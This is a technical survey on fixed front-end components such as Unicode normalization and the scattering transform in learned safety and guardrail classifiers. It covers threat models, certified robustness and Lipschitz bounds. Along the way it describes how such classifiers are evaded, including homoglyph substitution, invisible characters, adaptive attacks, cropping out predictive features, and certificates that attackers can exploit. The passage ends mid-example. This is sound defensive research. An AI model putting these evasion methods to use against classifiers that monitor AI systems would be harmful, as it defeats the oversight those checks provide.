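# Fixed invariant components in learned safety classifiers

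## Safety classifiers, evasion and fixed front ends

A safety classifier is a model that classifies content, or requests to a computer system, as harmful or harmless. Most assign a score to an image, message or conversation, and the operator sets a threshold above which to act. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, which documents the company's free classifier for text and images, suggests filtering the content, routing it to a reviewer or intervening with the account that sent it. Engineers build most safety classifiers by machine learning. They collect labelled examples and adjust a large function, usually a neural network, until its scores agree with the labels, without writing down a rule that separates harmful from harmless.

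Safety classifiers are used in everyday products. Apple's Communication Safety feature runs an image classifier on a child's phone and blurs incoming photos and videos that appear to show nudity, gore or violence before the child sees them. Gmail's spam filter classifies text, and spammers try to evade it with methods such as look-alike letters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing (Google, 2023).

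A guardrail classifier is a safety classifier that checks what goes into or comes out of a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Anthropic that scores a chatbot's reply together with the prompt, repeatedly, while the chatbot is still writing the reply. Other monitors use the model's internal state. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes small classifiers called probes, trained on the intermediate numbers that Gemini computes while processing a prompt, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini.

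All of these can miss harmful content or raise a false alarm over something innocent, and moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because this trade-off is so unfavourable there. A harmful prompt looks very much like an everyday question from someone defending a network.

### Evasion and threat models

Evasion means changing harmful content so that a classifier passes it while people still recognize it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first demonstrations against learned spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method that also works on neural networks. The attacker calculates which small change to the input moves the score most, then makes that change.

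Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that had been manipulated. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without optimizing the edits. This is mildly encouraging for hand-designed defenses, because a designer can anticipate crude, recurring edits.

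Testing whether a classifier resists evasion requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend that it cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Here, the attacker's goal is to get harmful content passed as harmless. For images, a distance limit usually defines the attacker's capabilities. The attacker may replace an image x with any image x′ within some small distance ε of it, for instance by shifting no pixel's brightness by more than ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit is a poor match for real threats, but defend it as a minimum because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Text has no equally natural notion of a small distance, as Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026)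 point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, so threat models for text often list permitted edits instead, such as one typo per word.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. With white-box access, the attacker knows all of it, including the network's weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the system. They let a defender keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying, as with a cryptographic key. The design of a fixed component is, almost by definition, not easy to replace, so it does not qualify.

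An adaptive attack is a test attack designed to break a specific defense, with full knowledge of how it works. Many defenses have looked good only because nobody had tried an adaptive attack on them. Vassilev and colleagues count ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs that one follow-up study broke, and thirteen defenses that another broke. Adaptive attacks remain a problem, and Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of these attacks.

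### What accuracy means under attack

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Robust accuracy is stricter. Write B(x) for the set of all changed versions of x that the threat model allows, x itself included, and y for the correct label:

- clean accuracy = the share of inputs with f(x) = y
- robust accuracy = the share of inputs with f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x)

The classifier therefore fails on an input if even one edit in B(x) succeeds. B(x) is usually far too large to search completely, so researchers estimate upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. An attack gives an upper bound because a better attack might have found more failures, as Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Encodings*. A certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the decision, gives a lower bound. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 messages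 right, an attack finds a working edit for 400 of those, and a proof covers 300 of the other 550. Clean accuracy is 95%, and robust accuracy is between 30% and 55%.

Ordinary testing does not close that gap. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately. Kezins and colleagues make the same complaint about guardrail classifiers, whose safety claims rest on red-teaming, in which people try to break the system. Red-teaming can rule out only the attacks that people tried. To see what a proof would reveal, they trained three classifiers for toxic text, drew boxes around the internal representations of known toxic messages, and calculated the lowest score anywhere inside each box. Every configuration of boxes contained points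 that the classifier would pass as harmless, although the classifiers had done well on ordinary tests. It is unclear how alarming this is, because nobody can turn such a point back into a message, and perhaps no real message lands there.

### Putting a fixed component in front

One proposed remedy splits the classifier into two parts:

f(x) = g(a(x))

Here *a* is a fixed front end, a step that people design by hand and training does not change. The learned part, *g*, receives only the output of *a*. Jones and colleagues build text classifiers in this form. Candidates for *a* include the scattering transform (a fixed cascade of wavelet filters for images), robust encodings (which map a word and its likely misspellings to the same symbol) and perceptual hashes (short fingerprints that stay similar when an image changes slightly).

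The case for the design is that if a(x) = a(x′), then g receives the same input both times, so f(x) = f(x′). This is true for every g, however large or badly trained. *ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025) presents Google's open image filter, which has four billion parameters, and nobody can tell from them how it will treat a doctored picture. With a in front of the filter, nobody would need to examine the parameters to know that an edit a removes completely can't change the output.

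The Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а are homoglyphs, meaning they look the same on screen but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters. A sender can write "paypal" with either letter, and the word will look the same to a reader.

| | All Latin letters | With Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| What a person sees | paypal | pаypаl |
| Character codes | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C | 0070 0430 0079 0070 0430 006C |
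| What g receives without a | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C | 0070 0430 0079 0070 0430 006C |
| What g receives with a | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C |

Without a, the two spellings reach g as different inputs. g may have been trained on thousands of scam messages containing the left-hand spelling and none containing the right-hand one, so its output for the right-hand one is unpredictable. The front end in the bottom row is a normalization step, which converts different codes for the same visible text into one. The Unicode Consortium publishes such a procedure for catching spoofed names and addresses. For left-to-right text, it separates letters from their accents, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group, and separates accents again. Both spellings become the same string, which the Consortium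 calls their skeleton.

This is exact invariance, meaning that the output does not change at all under a given set of changes to the input. The guarantee covers only those changes. If a sender puts a space in the middle of the word, or describes the company without naming it, the one-line argument does not apply.

### What the front end must keep

A front end that maps every input to the same value is invariant to every possible edit, but it is useless because g can no longer tell a scam from a birthday greeting. One that passes every input through unchanged keeps all the information but gives no protection. Any useful front end a lies between these extremes, and g also loses whatever information a discards to defeat the attacker.

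The Unicode procedure maps the digit 1 to the letter l, so the road "A1" and the name "Al" get the same skeleton. A collision occurs when a fixed component maps two inputs with different content to the same or a matching output. Some collisions are unavoidable. Jones and colleagues point out that "at" and "aunt" are each one typo away from "aut", so a front end that gives each word the same output as all its typos must give "at" and "aunt" the same output.

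If a front end gives X the same output as Y, and Y the same output as Z, then X and Z also share an output, even when they hardly resemble each other. The Unicode Consortium accepts this for the sake of simplicity and admits that its test may be "overly inclusive" as a result. With images, a long enough series of one-shade changes to single pixels can turn any photograph into any other. A front end with exact invariance to all such changes would therefore give every photograph the same output and be useless to a classifier.

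Front ends for images therefore often aim for stability, which lets the output move but limits how far:

‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The bars stand for distance, and the smallest L that makes the inequality true for all pairs of inputs is the Lipschitz constant of a, the largest factor by which a can stretch the distance between two inputs. Take a front end that replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. If an attacker shifts no pixel by more than two shades, no average shifts by more than two shades either, so on that measure of distance L is at most 1. (Jones and colleagues use the word "stability" for something else, namely how often an encoding maps a sentence and all its permitted misspellings to the same output.)

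Stability is a weaker guarantee than invariance. Under exact invariance the decision cannot change, but under stability g still receives a slightly different input, which may be enough to change its output. If g switches from "harmful" to "harmless" between an average brightness of 127 and one of 128, a shift of two shades can change the decision. A bound on a therefore protects the decision only in combination with a bound on g and enough margin, meaning that the winning class's score lies far enough above the next one. A front end that has merely survived every known attack has neither guarantee. It may be very robust, but without a proof, its accuracy under those attacks is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

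How much information the front end a can safely discard depends on the task. Jones and colleagues give an example with whole numbers, where a can merge 2 and 6 if g only has to tell odd from even, but not if g needs the remainder after division by three. Similarly, a normalization that is harmless in a spam filter could ruin a classifier that has to tell part numbers apart.

### Harder to evade, and at what cost

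An evaluation of any such front end needs to establish whether it makes the whole classifier harder to evade, and how much it reduces clean accuracy and adds to false alarms and computing time. *SoK*, a survey of moderation for encrypted messaging (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), gives rough figures for several automated ways of detecting content. Exact matching compares a file's fingerprint with a list and tolerates no edits. Perceptual matching does the same with a fingerprint that tolerates small edits.

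| Method | False alarms per harmless item | Time per item | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | about 10⁻³⁸ | 1 ms to 2 s | easiest |
| Perceptual matching | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ | similar | moderate to hard |
| Machine learning | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 500 ms to 10 s | not determined |

The times include the cryptography that encrypted services need, so they overstate how long the same methods take elsewhere. The first two rows illustrate the trade-off described above. Tolerating edits makes evasion harder but also makes false alarms many orders of magnitude more common.

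Guardrail classifiers can tolerate few added false alarms and little added computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use. Their newer system flags 0.05% of exchanges. A front end that added 0.1 percentage points in false alarms would triple that rate. Computing time is likely to matter less, at least for a front end as simple as a character table, given that Kramár and colleagues say monitoring with a second, comparably capable language model can cost up to twice as much as running the first alone.

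Theorems, experiments and deployed systems each provide part of the evidence. A theorem covers every change in its threat model, including unforeseen ones, but only under its own assumptions, and a theorem about a alone does not cover g. Experiments measure clean accuracy and false alarms directly, but they are informative about evasion only if they compare the hybrid with a similar g trained without a and let the attacker adapt to both. Deployed systems face real attackers and real traffic, which no laboratory can imitate well, but they are the hardest to learn from. For example, Scheffler and Mayer note that services looking for known child abuse images keep their lists of fingerprints secret, partly to prevent evasion. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to measure how often evasion succeeds.

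## What the scattering transform is proved to keep stable

Shifting a photograph two pixels to the left changes nearly every pixel value, but people see the same photograph. Stéphane Mallat designed the scattering transform so that edits like this would barely change its output. The transform has layers like a neural network, but its designers choose every filter in advance. Mallat constructed it and proved its main properties in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011). Bruna and Mallat fed its output to simple learned image classifiers in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012).

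### How the transform works

A wavelet is a wave that fades out after a few oscillations and whose values add up to zero. To convolve an image with it, a program slides the wavelet across the image, multiplies it by the pixels underneath at each position, and adds up the products. The result is large where the image has detail of about the same size and direction as the wavelet, and zero where the image is flat. Bruna and Mallat use copies of one wavelet in six orientations and several sizes, with each size twice as large as the one before.

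The transform then takes absolute values and averages them over a window. The table below uses a single row of pixels to show why it needs every step. The wavelet is a crude one, half the difference between a pixel and its left-hand neighbour. The inputs are fine stripes (1 is white, 0 is black), the same stripes moved by one pixel, and plain grey.

| | Stripes | Stripes moved by one pixel | Plain grey |
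|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| Average of the pixels | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| After the wavelet | ½, −½, ½, −½ | −½, ½, −½, ½ | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Absolute values | ½, ½, ½, ½ | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average of the absolute values | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Averaging the pixels directly gives ½ in every column, so a front end that only blurred its input could not distinguish stripes from grey. The wavelet separates them, but its output changes sign when the stripes move. Averaging at that point would give zero for all three inputs, because the positive and negative values cancel. Mallat shows that any linear step here would have the same problem. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the final average is the same for both sets of stripes and different for the grey.

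(Real scattering transforms use complex wavelets, which combine two waves a quarter of a cycle apart. The absolute value then varies smoothly across the image, where a single wave would leave a kink at every sign change.)

The window is about 2^J pixels wide, where J is a whole number the designer picks, so J = 3 gives a width of about 8 pixels. The output hardly changes under shifts much smaller than the window. A wider window tolerates larger shifts but loses more information about where things are.

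Averaging also loses the pattern inside the window. Strong stripes in half the window give the same average as stripes of half the strength throughout. The transform therefore repeats the procedure on the absolute values before averaging them. A larger wavelet responds to the border where the strong stripes stop, and finds nothing in the uniform ones. Written out, the outputs of the first three layers are

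- x ⋆ φ
- |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ
- ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

where x is the image, ⋆ is convolution, φ is the averaging window, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ run through the wavelets of all sizes and orientations. Bruna and Mallat show two very different images that share all their |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ values, and only the next layer tells them apart.

More layers are possible, but they capture little from ordinary photographs. Bruna and Mallat measured how much of an image's energy (the sum of its squared values) each layer captures in a standard photo collection. With J = 3, the plain average held 76.3%, one round of wavelets 21.9%, two rounds 1.5% and three rounds 0.02%. Most users therefore stop after two rounds. With the same J and six wavelet orientations, two rounds turn a 32×32 image into 127 averages at each of 16 positions, or 2,032 numbers per colour in place of 1,024 pixels. Computing time grows only slightly faster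 than the number of pixels.

The decay is fast for typical images, but *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (2026), an account of the theory, cites a proof that it can be arbitrarily slow for general inputs. A two-round transform could therefore discard much more of an image designed to slow the decay than of a typical one.

### Why Fourier magnitudes are not enough

Fourier magnitudes are a much simpler way to ignore shifts. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves that extend across the whole picture, and the magnitudes are the strengths of those waves. Shifting the image moves the waves but keeps their strengths exactly the same.

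Fourier magnitudes are not stable under stretching. Mallat considers a pattern of frequency ξ and stretches it by a small fraction s, which moves its frequency to (1 − s)ξ. The Fourier magnitudes then change by roughly s · ξ · ‖x‖, and since ξ can be as high as the image allows, no fixed multiple of s bounds the change. If a fabric pattern in a photograph repeats 100 times across the frame, a 1% stretch reduces that to 99, so the magnitude at frequency 100 drops to near zero and the magnitude at 99 rises. A broad pattern that repeats twice goes to 1.98, and its Fourier magnitudes barely change. ENS's *Scattering for Image Recognition*, a page from Mallat's group in Paris, illustrates this with a small patch of waves that the group enlarged and rotated slightly. Most of the patch's Fourier energy moved to other frequencies, while most of its scattering energy stayed in place.

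Wavelets are more stable because the small ones, which pick up high frequencies, each respond to a wide band. A wavelet centred on 100 repeats might respond to anything between 70 and 140, so a move from 100 to 99 makes little difference. This tolerance requires the width of the band to grow in proportion to the frequency. *The stability landscape* proves that directional filters with narrower bands, such as curvelets and shearlets, lose this tolerance, and that arbitrarily small warps can push energy from one band into the next. Filters with narrower bands would therefore give the learned part more detail but lose the guarantee, unless the input images are smooth enough.

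Like the scattering transform, Fourier magnitudes with the usual scaling never increase the distance between two images, so they are stable to added noise. Stability to warps is a different property, which Mallat proves separately for the scattering transform.

### Mallat's bounds

For added noise, the result is

‖S(x) − S(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖

where S(x) is the full list of outputs for image x, and the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one (square the differences, add them up, take the root). The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1. The proof is short. The wavelets and the window together divide up the energy of the difference between two images without adding any. Absolute values never move two numbers further apart. Each layer repeats these operations, so no layer can increase the distance, and dropping the deeper layers can't either.

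Mallat also proves that, for suitable wavelets, ‖S(x)‖ = ‖x‖. This keeps the transform from throwing everything away, but it also means that the Lipschitz constant cannot be lower than 1, because the distance between any image and a completely black one stays exactly the same. It is easy to see which noise gets through. A slow change in brightness across the image passes the averaging window at nearly full strength. (The wavelets that Bruna and Mallat use in practice satisfy the energy condition only approximately, and one pass through them can lose up to a quarter of the energy.)

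The bound for warps needs more notation. Let τ(u) be the displacement at point u, so that the warped image x_τ has at u the value that x had at u − τ(u). If τ is the same everywhere, the warp is a plain shift. Mallat's theorem then states that

‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · n · ‖x‖ · (2^−J · |τ| + J · |∇τ| + |Hτ|)

Here n is the number of layers, which is 3 for the plain average and two rounds of wavelets, and C is a constant that depends on the wavelets but not on the image or the warp. |τ|, |∇τ| and |Hτ| are the largest values of the displacement, its gradient and its second derivative anywhere in the image. (This is the version for J of at least 1. Mallat's main statement has a logarithm where this one has J.) For a 32×32 image and J = 3, two simple edits give these values:

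| Term | What it measures | Shift by one pixel | Enlargement by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−J · \|τ\| | how far points move, relative to the window | 0.125 | 0.03 |
| J · \|∇τ\| | how strongly the warp stretches the image locally | 0 | 0.03 |
| \|Hτ\| | how abruptly the stretching changes from place to place | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the window halves the contribution of the shift but adds another |∇τ|. Mallat proves that shifts have no effect in the limit of an infinitely wide window.

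The theorem requires a warp with two derivatives and a gradient of at most ½, which rules out tearing and folding. Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity*, showed that slightly more than one derivative is enough. With less than one, stability can fail, and the case of exactly one is open. Their counterexample repeatedly halves the scale of both an image and a warp. The displacements tend to zero while the local stretching stays the same, and the warp still changes the output by at least a fixed amount. A threat model that limits only how far each point may move is therefore too loose for the theorem, at least until the pattern shrinks to the size of a pixel.

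Mallat gives no value for C, which is a bigger practical problem because nobody can calculate the bound for a particular photograph. *Random Dyadic Shift Scattering* (Chung, 2026) gives explicit constants for a related one-dimensional transform. Before the final averaging, a warp moves the features and also changes them by at most 10.4 times the number of scales times the local stretch times the length of the signal. With four scales and a 1% stretch, this bound is about 42% of the signal's length, though the real change is presumably much smaller. For smooth wavelets and smooth warps, Chung also proves a bound whose constant does not grow with the number of scales, but gives no explicit value for that constant.

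Mallat's warp theorem is a meaningful result. *The stability landscape* describes it as still the only result of its kind that covers the transform at full depth. Many other stability results for scattering transforms follow from properties of the images. A blurry image barely changes when warped, so any front end with Lipschitz constant 1 is stable on it, even one that returns the image unchanged. Mallat's theorem also applies to images with sharp detail. In the stripe example, moving fine black-and-white stripes by one pixel in a 32×32 colour image changes all 3,072 values by the maximum amount, a distance of 55.4, but the scattering output does not change away from the edges.

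### From the front end to the decision

The learned part g still has to turn these outputs into a decision. Let m be its margin on a given image, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between its two scores, "harmful" and "harmless". If an attacker changes the image by a distance r:

1. The scattering output moves by at most r.
2. The score difference falls by at most L · r.
3. The decision stays the same as long as L · r is smaller than m.

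This gives a certified radius of m/L, meaning that no change shorter than m/L can alter the decision. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) was among the first papers to use this relationship to certify neural networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the method, gives a smaller radius of m/(√2 · L) for when L bounds the whole list of scores instead of their difference.

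If m = 2 and L = 40, the certified radius is 0.05. Attack experiments commonly allow a change of 8/255 in every value, which most people would not notice. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the length of that change is (8/255) · √3072, or about 1.74, which is about 35 times the certified radius. To certify a change that large, g would need a margin of about 70 at the same L, or an L of about 1.15 at the same margin.

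| Change to a 32×32 colour image | Length | Multiple of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One shade in 162 of the 3,072 values | 0.05 | 1 |
| One shade in every value | 0.22 | 4 |
| Eight shades in every value | 1.74 | 35 |
| Whole image brighter by a tenth of the full range | 5.54 | 111 |
| Sticker over 5% of the image, half the range away from what it covers | 6.2 | 124 |

None of this proves that an attack exists at these distances, and the classifier may well survive changes beyond the certified radius.

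The more serious objection is that this calculation doesn't show that the front end contributes anything. Passing the pixels through unchanged also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the result would be the same without a front end. Rescaling doesn't help, because dividing every scattering output by ten would reduce the constant to 0.1 but require g to be ten times as sensitive to reach the same margin. The transform improves the certificate only if a g that works on scattering outputs can achieve a given margin with a smaller L than a g that works on pixels. Mallat's theorems are about S alone, so this has to be tested by experiment.

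The case for the transform is stronger for warps, where raw pixels have no comparable bound, but L is a problem there too. Mallat shows that enlarging an image by a small fraction s moves the full scattering output by at least half of s · ‖x‖. A 32×32 colour image whose values are typically around 0.5 has a norm ‖x‖ of about 27.7, so a 1% enlargement moves the output by at least 0.14. With m = 2 and L = 40, g can tolerate only 0.05. A better value for C would not help, because the output does move that far.

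### Why ordinary training does not keep L small

The value L = 40 was invented. Computing L exactly for a real network is NP-hard, so researchers estimate it. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked two estimates during training. The lower one is the network's steepest slope at its training examples, and the upper one is the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the layers.

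During training, the lower estimate rose 63-fold in a small network and 40-fold in a much wider one. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the two estimates ended up about 40 orders of magnitude apart, and the upper one was already around 10²⁷ before training. With a margin of 2, an upper estimate of 10²⁷ would certify a radius of 2 × 10⁻²⁷. In a toy problem that Khromov and Singh could check by brute force, the steepest slope they found was 144, close to the lower estimate of 136 and far from the upper estimate of 389. The true L of most networks is therefore probably far below the upper estimate, but a proof can only use the upper estimate.

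These networks had no scattering transform in front, but there is little reason to expect that adding one would change their behaviour, because nothing in the training procedure would limit L. Ordinary training pushes the correct class's score above the others, most easily by scaling all the scores up. Multiplying them by ten turns a margin of 2 into 20 and an L of 40 into 400, so the radius stays at 0.05. This is why Brau and colleagues warn that a large margin means nothing unless L is known.

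If g is a transformer, the architecture behind most current guardrail classifiers, L may not exist. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention, which compares parts of the input by multiplying them together, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Restricting the inputs to a bounded range makes the constant finite but not necessarily useful. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes an attempt to limit this constant in a language model with 145 million parameters. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21% of the text correctly. The bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴ to match the 39.4% of an ordinary model. Smaller image classifiers are easier to constrain, and some certificates, such as those from randomized smoothing, do not require L.

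### Edits inside and outside the theorems

Mallat's theorems are informative about small shifts, gentle warps and faint noise, which are realistic edits. Photographing a screen at a slight angle produces a smooth warp plus noise, and so does scanning.

The warp theorem does not cover larger geometric changes. Mirroring an image corresponds to a displacement with a gradient of 2, four times the theorem's limit, and a quarter turn also exceeds that limit. Designers can add exact invariance to rotation by averaging over all orientations of the wavelets. Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Scattering*, recommend doing this only where the task permits it, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

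Cropping and overlays are not warps, because a displacement can only rearrange what is already in the image. It can't restore a cropped strip or add a sticker. The noise bound holds for any two images, but it is useless at such distances. The sticker in the table has a length of 6.2, so the bound allows the output to move by up to 6.2. The same problem arises when the whole image is made slightly brighter, which viewers would consider a trivial edit, but this case has a remedy. Because wavelets sum to zero, a uniform change in brightness affects only the plain average x ⋆ φ, so a classifier that ignores this output is unaffected.

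The bounds also limit how far the output moves whether or not an edit changes what the image shows. Bruna and Mallat don't aim for complete invariance to warps because a warp can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. Fichera and colleagues point out that a series of small warps can do the same. For a safety classifier, the danger is a small edit that makes a harmless image harmful, such as changing one word on a sign. The more stable the front end is, the less that edit changes the input to g.

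### Why text has no direct counterpart

These results are all about functions that take numerical values over a continuous space. Text has no such values or space. Its characters have numerical codes, but the distances between the codes mean nothing. Changing "kill" to "kiss" changes the meaning and moves two character codes by 7 each. Replacing both Latin a's in "paypal" with the Cyrillic look-alike makes no visible difference, but it moves two codes by 975 each, about 140 times as far.

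Warps have no equivalent in text either. A letter cannot move by a third of a position, so a sentence cannot be stretched by 1%. Inserting one letter moves every later letter by a full position and leaves the earlier ones in place. Even if we treat that jump as a gradient, its value is 1, twice the limit in Mallat's theorem.

A scattering transform could be applied to the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. The noise bound would hold, since *Geometric Scattering on Measure Spaces* (2022) extends it from flat images to signals on much more general domains. But an attacker who edits text swaps one word for another and cannot add just a little noise to a word's numbers. The model's internal table determines how far apart the two words' numbers are, and that distance is not guaranteed to be small, even for a misspelling or a synonym.

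A more natural measure for text is edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained text classifiers whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in this measure, so the same margin argument works. The guarantee comes from constraining the learned network and involves no fixed front end. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, they certified 38.80% of articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. A paraphrase can easily take dozens of edits, while adding "not" to "I will hurt you" takes only four and reverses its meaning.

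## Proofs that invariance can make a classifier easier to fool

A stable front end also reduces the effect of edits that change what an image shows, so the classifier behind it can fail by reacting too little as well as too much. Researchers first showed that learned networks can react too little, and later proved related results about invariances that designers build in.

### Excessive invariance in trained networks

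Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, replaced the visible content of images without changing the scores that a network gave them. They used an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs and can run backwards to recover the image exactly. For handwritten digits, ten of the outputs are the scores for the ten digits, and the classifier makes no use of the others. To build an image, they

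1. ran a picture of one digit, say a 3, through the network and kept its ten scores,
2. ran a picture of another digit, say an 8, through it and kept all the other outputs,
3. joined the two sets and ran the network backwards.

The new image has exactly the scores of the 3 but looks like an 8, so the scores don't capture everything that makes a 3 look like a 3. If they did, the image would show a 3, perhaps in the handwriting of the 8. The same thing happened on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where all 1,000 scores stayed the same while the picture showed something else. The network's first guess was wrong for 29.5% of photographs, about the same as the 30.4% for ResNet18, a common image classifier. A step-by-step search for matching images found the same problem in ResNet152, which cannot run backwards.

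Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which a network can meet by using only a few features that predict the label. To test this, they added one pixel to every training digit, whose position indicated the label, and left it out of the test images. The error rate rose from 0 to 74% for an ordinary network and to 57% for the invertible one. They then trained the invertible network against a second classifier that predicted the digit from the unused outputs, which reduced the error to 35%. On ordinary digits, swapping the unused outputs of a network trained this way changed only the handwriting.

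A safety classifier could easily have the same weakness. If most of the violent images in its training data carry one website's logo, an attacker may only need to crop out the logo. But these networks had no fixed front end, so the result is not evidence against using one. A front end mainly affects how the weakness can be fixed, because training g better can't restore what a has discarded.

### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

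Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider edits up to some size ε and define two errors. In a sensitivity error, the classifier changes its decision although people would give the image the same label as before. In an invariance error, people would give it a different label but the classifier keeps its decision. A safety classifier can make both errors in both directions:

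| Edit | What people see | Decision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on a threat | still a threat | changes to harmless | sensitivity, missed threat |
| Faint noise on a holiday photo | still harmless | changes to harmful | sensitivity, false alarm |
| One new word turns a sign into a threat | now a threat | stays harmless | invariance, missed threat |
| One new word removes the threat | now harmless | stays harmful | invariance, false alarm |

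The trade-off arises because simple distances do not match human judgment. For a 32×32 colour photo of a sign, brightening every pixel by a tenth of the full range is an edit of length 5.54 and changes nothing that matters. Replacing a word that covers 1% of the photo, which changes those pixels by half the range, is an edit of length only about 2.8. A classifier that is robust only up to 2.7 can still fail on the brighter photo, while one that is robust up to 5.6 must ignore the new word.

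A better distance measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task. If every image were closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

The argument shows that robustness within a fixed distance is the wrong goal when the distance is large enough to include changes of meaning. It does not prove that every classifier must make one of these errors, since a classifier that always agreed with people would make neither.

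Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 images of handwritten digits. They wrote a program that edits a digit towards the most similar example of a different digit, and one of them also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of edited and original digits. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of these people agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the edit | Success, by program | Success, by hand |
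|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed (about 26 of 784 in successful cases) | 55% | not listed |
| Every pixel by at most 0.3 of the full range | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.4 of the full range | 37% | 88% |

They ran the edited digits through a classifier certified to be at least 87% accurate under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 edits at that limit, the classifier's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but they matched the labels people now gave only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade edits, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it had certified the old label for images that now showed a different digit. Undefended networks did better than the robust ones. Among the program's edits at 0.4 that had changed the label people gave, an undefended network matched the new label on 51%, and a defended network that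 had scored 60% in ordinary robustness tests matched it on 8%.

These are large edits. A limit of 0.4 allows a pixel to change by 102 of 255 shades, while image experiments commonly allow 8, and few photographs change their meaning within 8 shades. But Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained to resist changes below 0.1, or about 25 shades, already did worse than undefended ones on the edited digits. They also cite work in which a change of 16 shades made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Photographs with small but important objects are probably the most vulnerable, because a small edit is enough to cover the object.

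For a safety classifier, a certificate can help the attacker. If the classifier provably passes every image within ε of a harmless photo, an attacker who can turn that photo into a threat with a change of at most ε is guaranteed to get it through. An operator could avoid this by seeking guarantees only for harmful images, so that everything within ε of a threat is flagged, but the classifier would then wrongly flag the harmless photo too.

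An exactly invariant fixed front end guarantees these errors wherever it gives inputs with different labels the same output, as word encodings and image hashes sometimes do. Removing brightness is a more favourable case, because it lets the classifier tolerate the edit of length 5.54 without also having to tolerate the new word at distance 2.8.

### One white dot against one black dot

An invariance can do harm even when it never merges inputs with different labels. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. The classifier must make the same decision for every shifted copy of an image, where pixels that leave on one side return on the other.

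Over all possible shifts, each weight multiplies each pixel equally often, so the average score of the shifted copies depends only on the image's mean brightness. If the scores of all the copies are on the same side of the threshold, their average is too. A shift-invariant linear classifier can therefore separate two classes only if every image in one class has a higher mean brightness than every image in the other. The margin is widest when all pixels have the same weight.

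The simplest example has one image per class, a white dot on grey and a black dot on grey. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1, and let d be the number of pixels.

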